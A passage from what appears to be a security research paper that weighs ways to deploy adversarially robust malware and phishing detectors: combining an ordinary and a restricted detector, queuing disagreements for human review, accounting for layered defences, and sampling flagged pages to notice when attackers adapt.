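When both detectors run together, stricter thresholds can remove most of the extra false alarms. In the Windows malware study, this combination lowered detection on clean data by one percentage point at nearly the same false-alarm rate, and guaranteed at least 56% detection against added content. The study did not include attacks on the ordinary detector. If added content cut that detector's detection rate to 40%, running both would catch more malware than the ordinary detector alone once about 6% of attackers adapted.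 Using only the monotone detector would catch more once about 37% adapted.

Another option is to have a person review the pages on which the detectors disagree. The company in the study by Draganovic and colleagues blocks pages that its detector classifies as phishing with high confidence and queues those with middling scores for its security staff. On δPhish, the HTML-only detector alone would flag at least 5,000 benign pages for every million scanned, and all of them would join such a queue. If no attackers adapted, the queue would also receive at most 30 phishing pages, less than 1% of the total. If all of them adapted, phishing would make up between 1% and 4%. Security teams do sometimes accept yields this low. At the five companies that Boulila and colleagues studied, 3.7% of the emails that employees reported as suspicious were malicious. But those teams handled about 14,000 reports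 a month, and a large web filter could add that many pages to the queue after scanning only a few million.

The gain in robustness also depends on the system's other defences. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point out that attackers have to get past the whole system, not just one model. If a blocklist would catch many of the pages that evade the full detector, replacing that detector with one that ignores easily changed features gains less than a test of the model alone suggests.

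The defender can also run the restricted detector without using it to block pages, which adds no false alarms for users. Analysts would label a random sample of the pages that only the restricted detector flags. A growing number of phishing pages among them would suggest that attackers had begun to change the other features, and the defender could switch detectors when the estimated share passed the break-even point. The sample would have to be large because nearly all of these pages are benign at first, and a trick that spreads through a popular phishing kit could do its damage before the analysts had enough examples to notice.
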